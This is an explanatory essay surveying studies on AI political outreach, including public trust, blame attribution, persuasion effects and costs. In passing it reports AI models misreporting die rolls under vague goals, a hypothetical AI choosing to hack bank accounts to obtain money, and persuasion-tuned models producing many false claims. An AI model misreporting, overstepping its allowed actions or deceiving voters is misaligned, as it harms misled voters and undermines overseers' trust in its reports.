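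An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, did more to stop the models from misreporting than a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong. Similarly, an outreach vendor should probably forbid its agent from misstating polling hours instead of telling it to be honest. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The study also involved only cents and had no political stakes.

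### What AI outreach does to trust in the sponsor

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied how the public feels about AI outreach. They published their hypotheses, then surveyed 1,800 people in the United Kingdom and 1,800 in the United States in February and March 2026. Respondents named a political issue they cared about, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them. The researchers varied whether the conversation would be with a human or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

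The table shows how much each change moved the average answer on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | AI instead of a human, US / UK | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |
| Feeling that the outreach threatens one's freedom | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Perceived positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
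| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the effect of AI on willingness in both countries and the effect of persuasion on willingness in the United States. The damage to the organization's reputation is moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations in each country, and using AI hurt it more than trying to persuade did.

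Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that using AI would increase the penalty for persuasion, but they found no such effect in either country. In the US, the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade people added up. In the UK, the combined penalty was smaller than the sum of the two on four of the six outcomes. Their figures imply that using AI worsened British views of the organization by about 0.63 points when the campaign offered information, but by about 0.33 when it tried to persuade. People who already dislike being lobbied may care less whether AI does it.

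The respondents judged outreach they had only read about, from a campaign they disagreed with, and they were told clearly that a chatbot would conduct it. A voter who gets a useful answer from a candidate she likes might be more forgiving. The study also didn't involve any mistake, so it measures disapproval of using AI rather than blame for a false statement. Still, respondents disapproved of the organization that chose to use the AI, and that choice is also the basis for responsibility in the tracing argument.

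The results give campaigns a reason not to disclose their use of AI where no law requires it. They are also somewhat reassuring, because the chatbot did not make people less willing to talk.

### How people divide the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings didn't have to add up to 100. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the average rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's average fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. These ratings barely changed when the AI also chose the goal.

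The version in which the user asks only for money is the closest to the worked case. Together with the dice experiments, it suggests that setting a vague goal leads to more dishonesty and less blame for the person who set it. But each version had only about 54 participants, and the AI in the story committed a deliberate crime, which people might judge differently from a mistake about polling hours.

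In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants rated the developer and the AI as about equally a cause of the harm. Ratings of the AI barely changed, but ratings of the user fell, although this user had also left the AI unsupervised, much like the person at home in the variant.

Another experiment kept the user's behavior the same but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. This change alone cut the user's blame from 50 to 28. Participants seem to have shared Danaher's view that blame shrinks when more parties share it. A campaign could exploit this by answering a complaint with a long account of its vendor, the vendor's software and the model that software runs on.

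Courts can't assign fault to an AI, so Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested who gets the blame instead. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving AI, such as a scam with a cloned voice and the deletion of a company's data. Each participant judged two cases, dividing the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the user who instructed it and the AI itself. About 36 percent assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

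One juror's answers about a leaked manuscript changed like this:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can be at fault | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| AI can't be at fault | 25% | 30% | 45% | — |

The victim's share of the blame more than doubled and the company's fell, although the accident was the same. How often jurors misallocated blame depends on where the AI's share should have gone. If the company should take on all of it, as an employer does for an employee, jurors misallocated some of the blame in 73 percent of the judgments that had faulted the AI. If every remaining party's share should grow in proportion, they did so in 27 percent. The lower figure is better evidence of a bias, because the higher one includes jurors who kept the remaining parties' relative shares the same.

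In the worked case, the vendor resembles the company, the committee resembles the user, and the misled voter is the victim. A juror who first blamed the agent might later decide that the voter should have checked the official hours. Under contributory negligence, the strictest American rule on a victim's own fault, she would recover no damages if she were found even 1 percent at fault. California bars defendants from blaming the AI, but they could still blame the voter.

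### Why blame in a survey doesn't settle responsibility

These experiments measure what people think, and people can be wrong about who deserves blame. The user in Carro and Lagnado's story did the same thing whether the AI had one component or two, so ratings of 50 and 28 cannot both be fair. A survey can show which facts affected people's judgments, but deciding which facts should affect them requires a theory of moral responsibility.

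Legal liability often doesn't depend on whom the public blames. The TCPA, for example, makes the caller pay regardless. People also distinguish blame from payment. In an earlier study by Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues discuss, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. Public opinion enters the law through juries, which decide whether a defendant was careless and how to divide the fault. The experiments may therefore help a lawyer predict a verdict, but they can't show that the verdict would be right.

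These studies are more useful for testing the factual claims in the philosophical arguments. For example, the mock jurors who shifted the AI's fault onto the victim support Danaher's worry that people will settle on a scapegoat. But people didn't stop blaming humans when the AI acted more independently. The user who asked only for money still got a rating of 50, and the careless developer also got plenty of blame. Whether or not there is a responsibility gap in theory, most people don't seem to conclude that nobody is responsible.

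Many people also seem to blame machines that they don't think can suffer, although Sparrow said that blaming such machines makes no sense. Two-thirds of the mock jurors rated the AI systems they use as having no capacity for pain or pleasure, and such beliefs were at most weakly related to how much fault they gave the AI. Sparrow could reply that these jurors are confused, since his claim is about when blame makes sense and a survey can't refute that. But he can't present it as a description of how people ordinarily blame.

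### How much an AI conversation changes

The harm an outreach agent can do depends partly on how persuasive it is. In a study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had instructions to stick to facts.

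The largest average shift was about four points on a 100-point scale, among people who had favored the other candidate. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) attributes this shift to the model arguing for Harris, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* attributes it to the model arguing for Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was not huge but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. The shift seldom changed how people planned to vote. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a real campaign might get different results.

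A far larger companion study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but many of those claims were wrong.

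Telling one version of GPT-4o to rely on information lowered the accuracy of its claims from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimated that a system tuned in every way for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation. About 30 percent of those claims, or six to seven per conversation, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

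This resembles the dial in the dice experiment, except that the person setting it may not know its effect. A vendor that tunes its agent to persuade as many voters as possible is likely to get more false claims, even if it never asks for them. The vendor has less excuse for not knowing this now that the research has been published.

Voters can't be expected to catch an AI's false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied. They conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on those who build and deploy the AI. The finding also weakens the argument that a misled voter should have known to check.

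In the same experiments, AI outperformed both champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed. An agent that sends texts may face similar limits on length. In fundraising for Save the Children, people who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who talked to a canvasser.

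Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the methods that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. An agent may therefore be better at getting supporters to the polls than at winning over the undecided voters it was sent to persuade. If it gives the wrong closing time for the polls, it does the most damage to those supporters, because they now intend to vote.

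### From paid participants to real voters

Nearly all of these participants were paid to take part, and real voters are harder to engage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) combined two survey experiments with a simulation of real-world campaigning to estimate the cost of persuasion by chatbot. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which currently work better on a large scale.

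At those prices, the committee's $80,000 would win over between 1,070 and 1,670 voters. But in Wisconsin, fewer than 1 percent of recipients replied to the texts. At that rate, 40,000 texts would start at most 400 conversations, and if one person in ten switched sides, the committee would gain at most 40 votes. Suppose, as before, that 400 texts gave the wrong closing time. If one in ten recipients of those texts arrived too late, 40 people would be unable to vote, so the agent's mistakes could affect as many votes as its arguments.

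Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign can work around this by texting people in the last week before the election. The forgotten agent in the variant can also reach voters that week, without anyone planning it, because it keeps messaging them until somebody stops it or the election is over.
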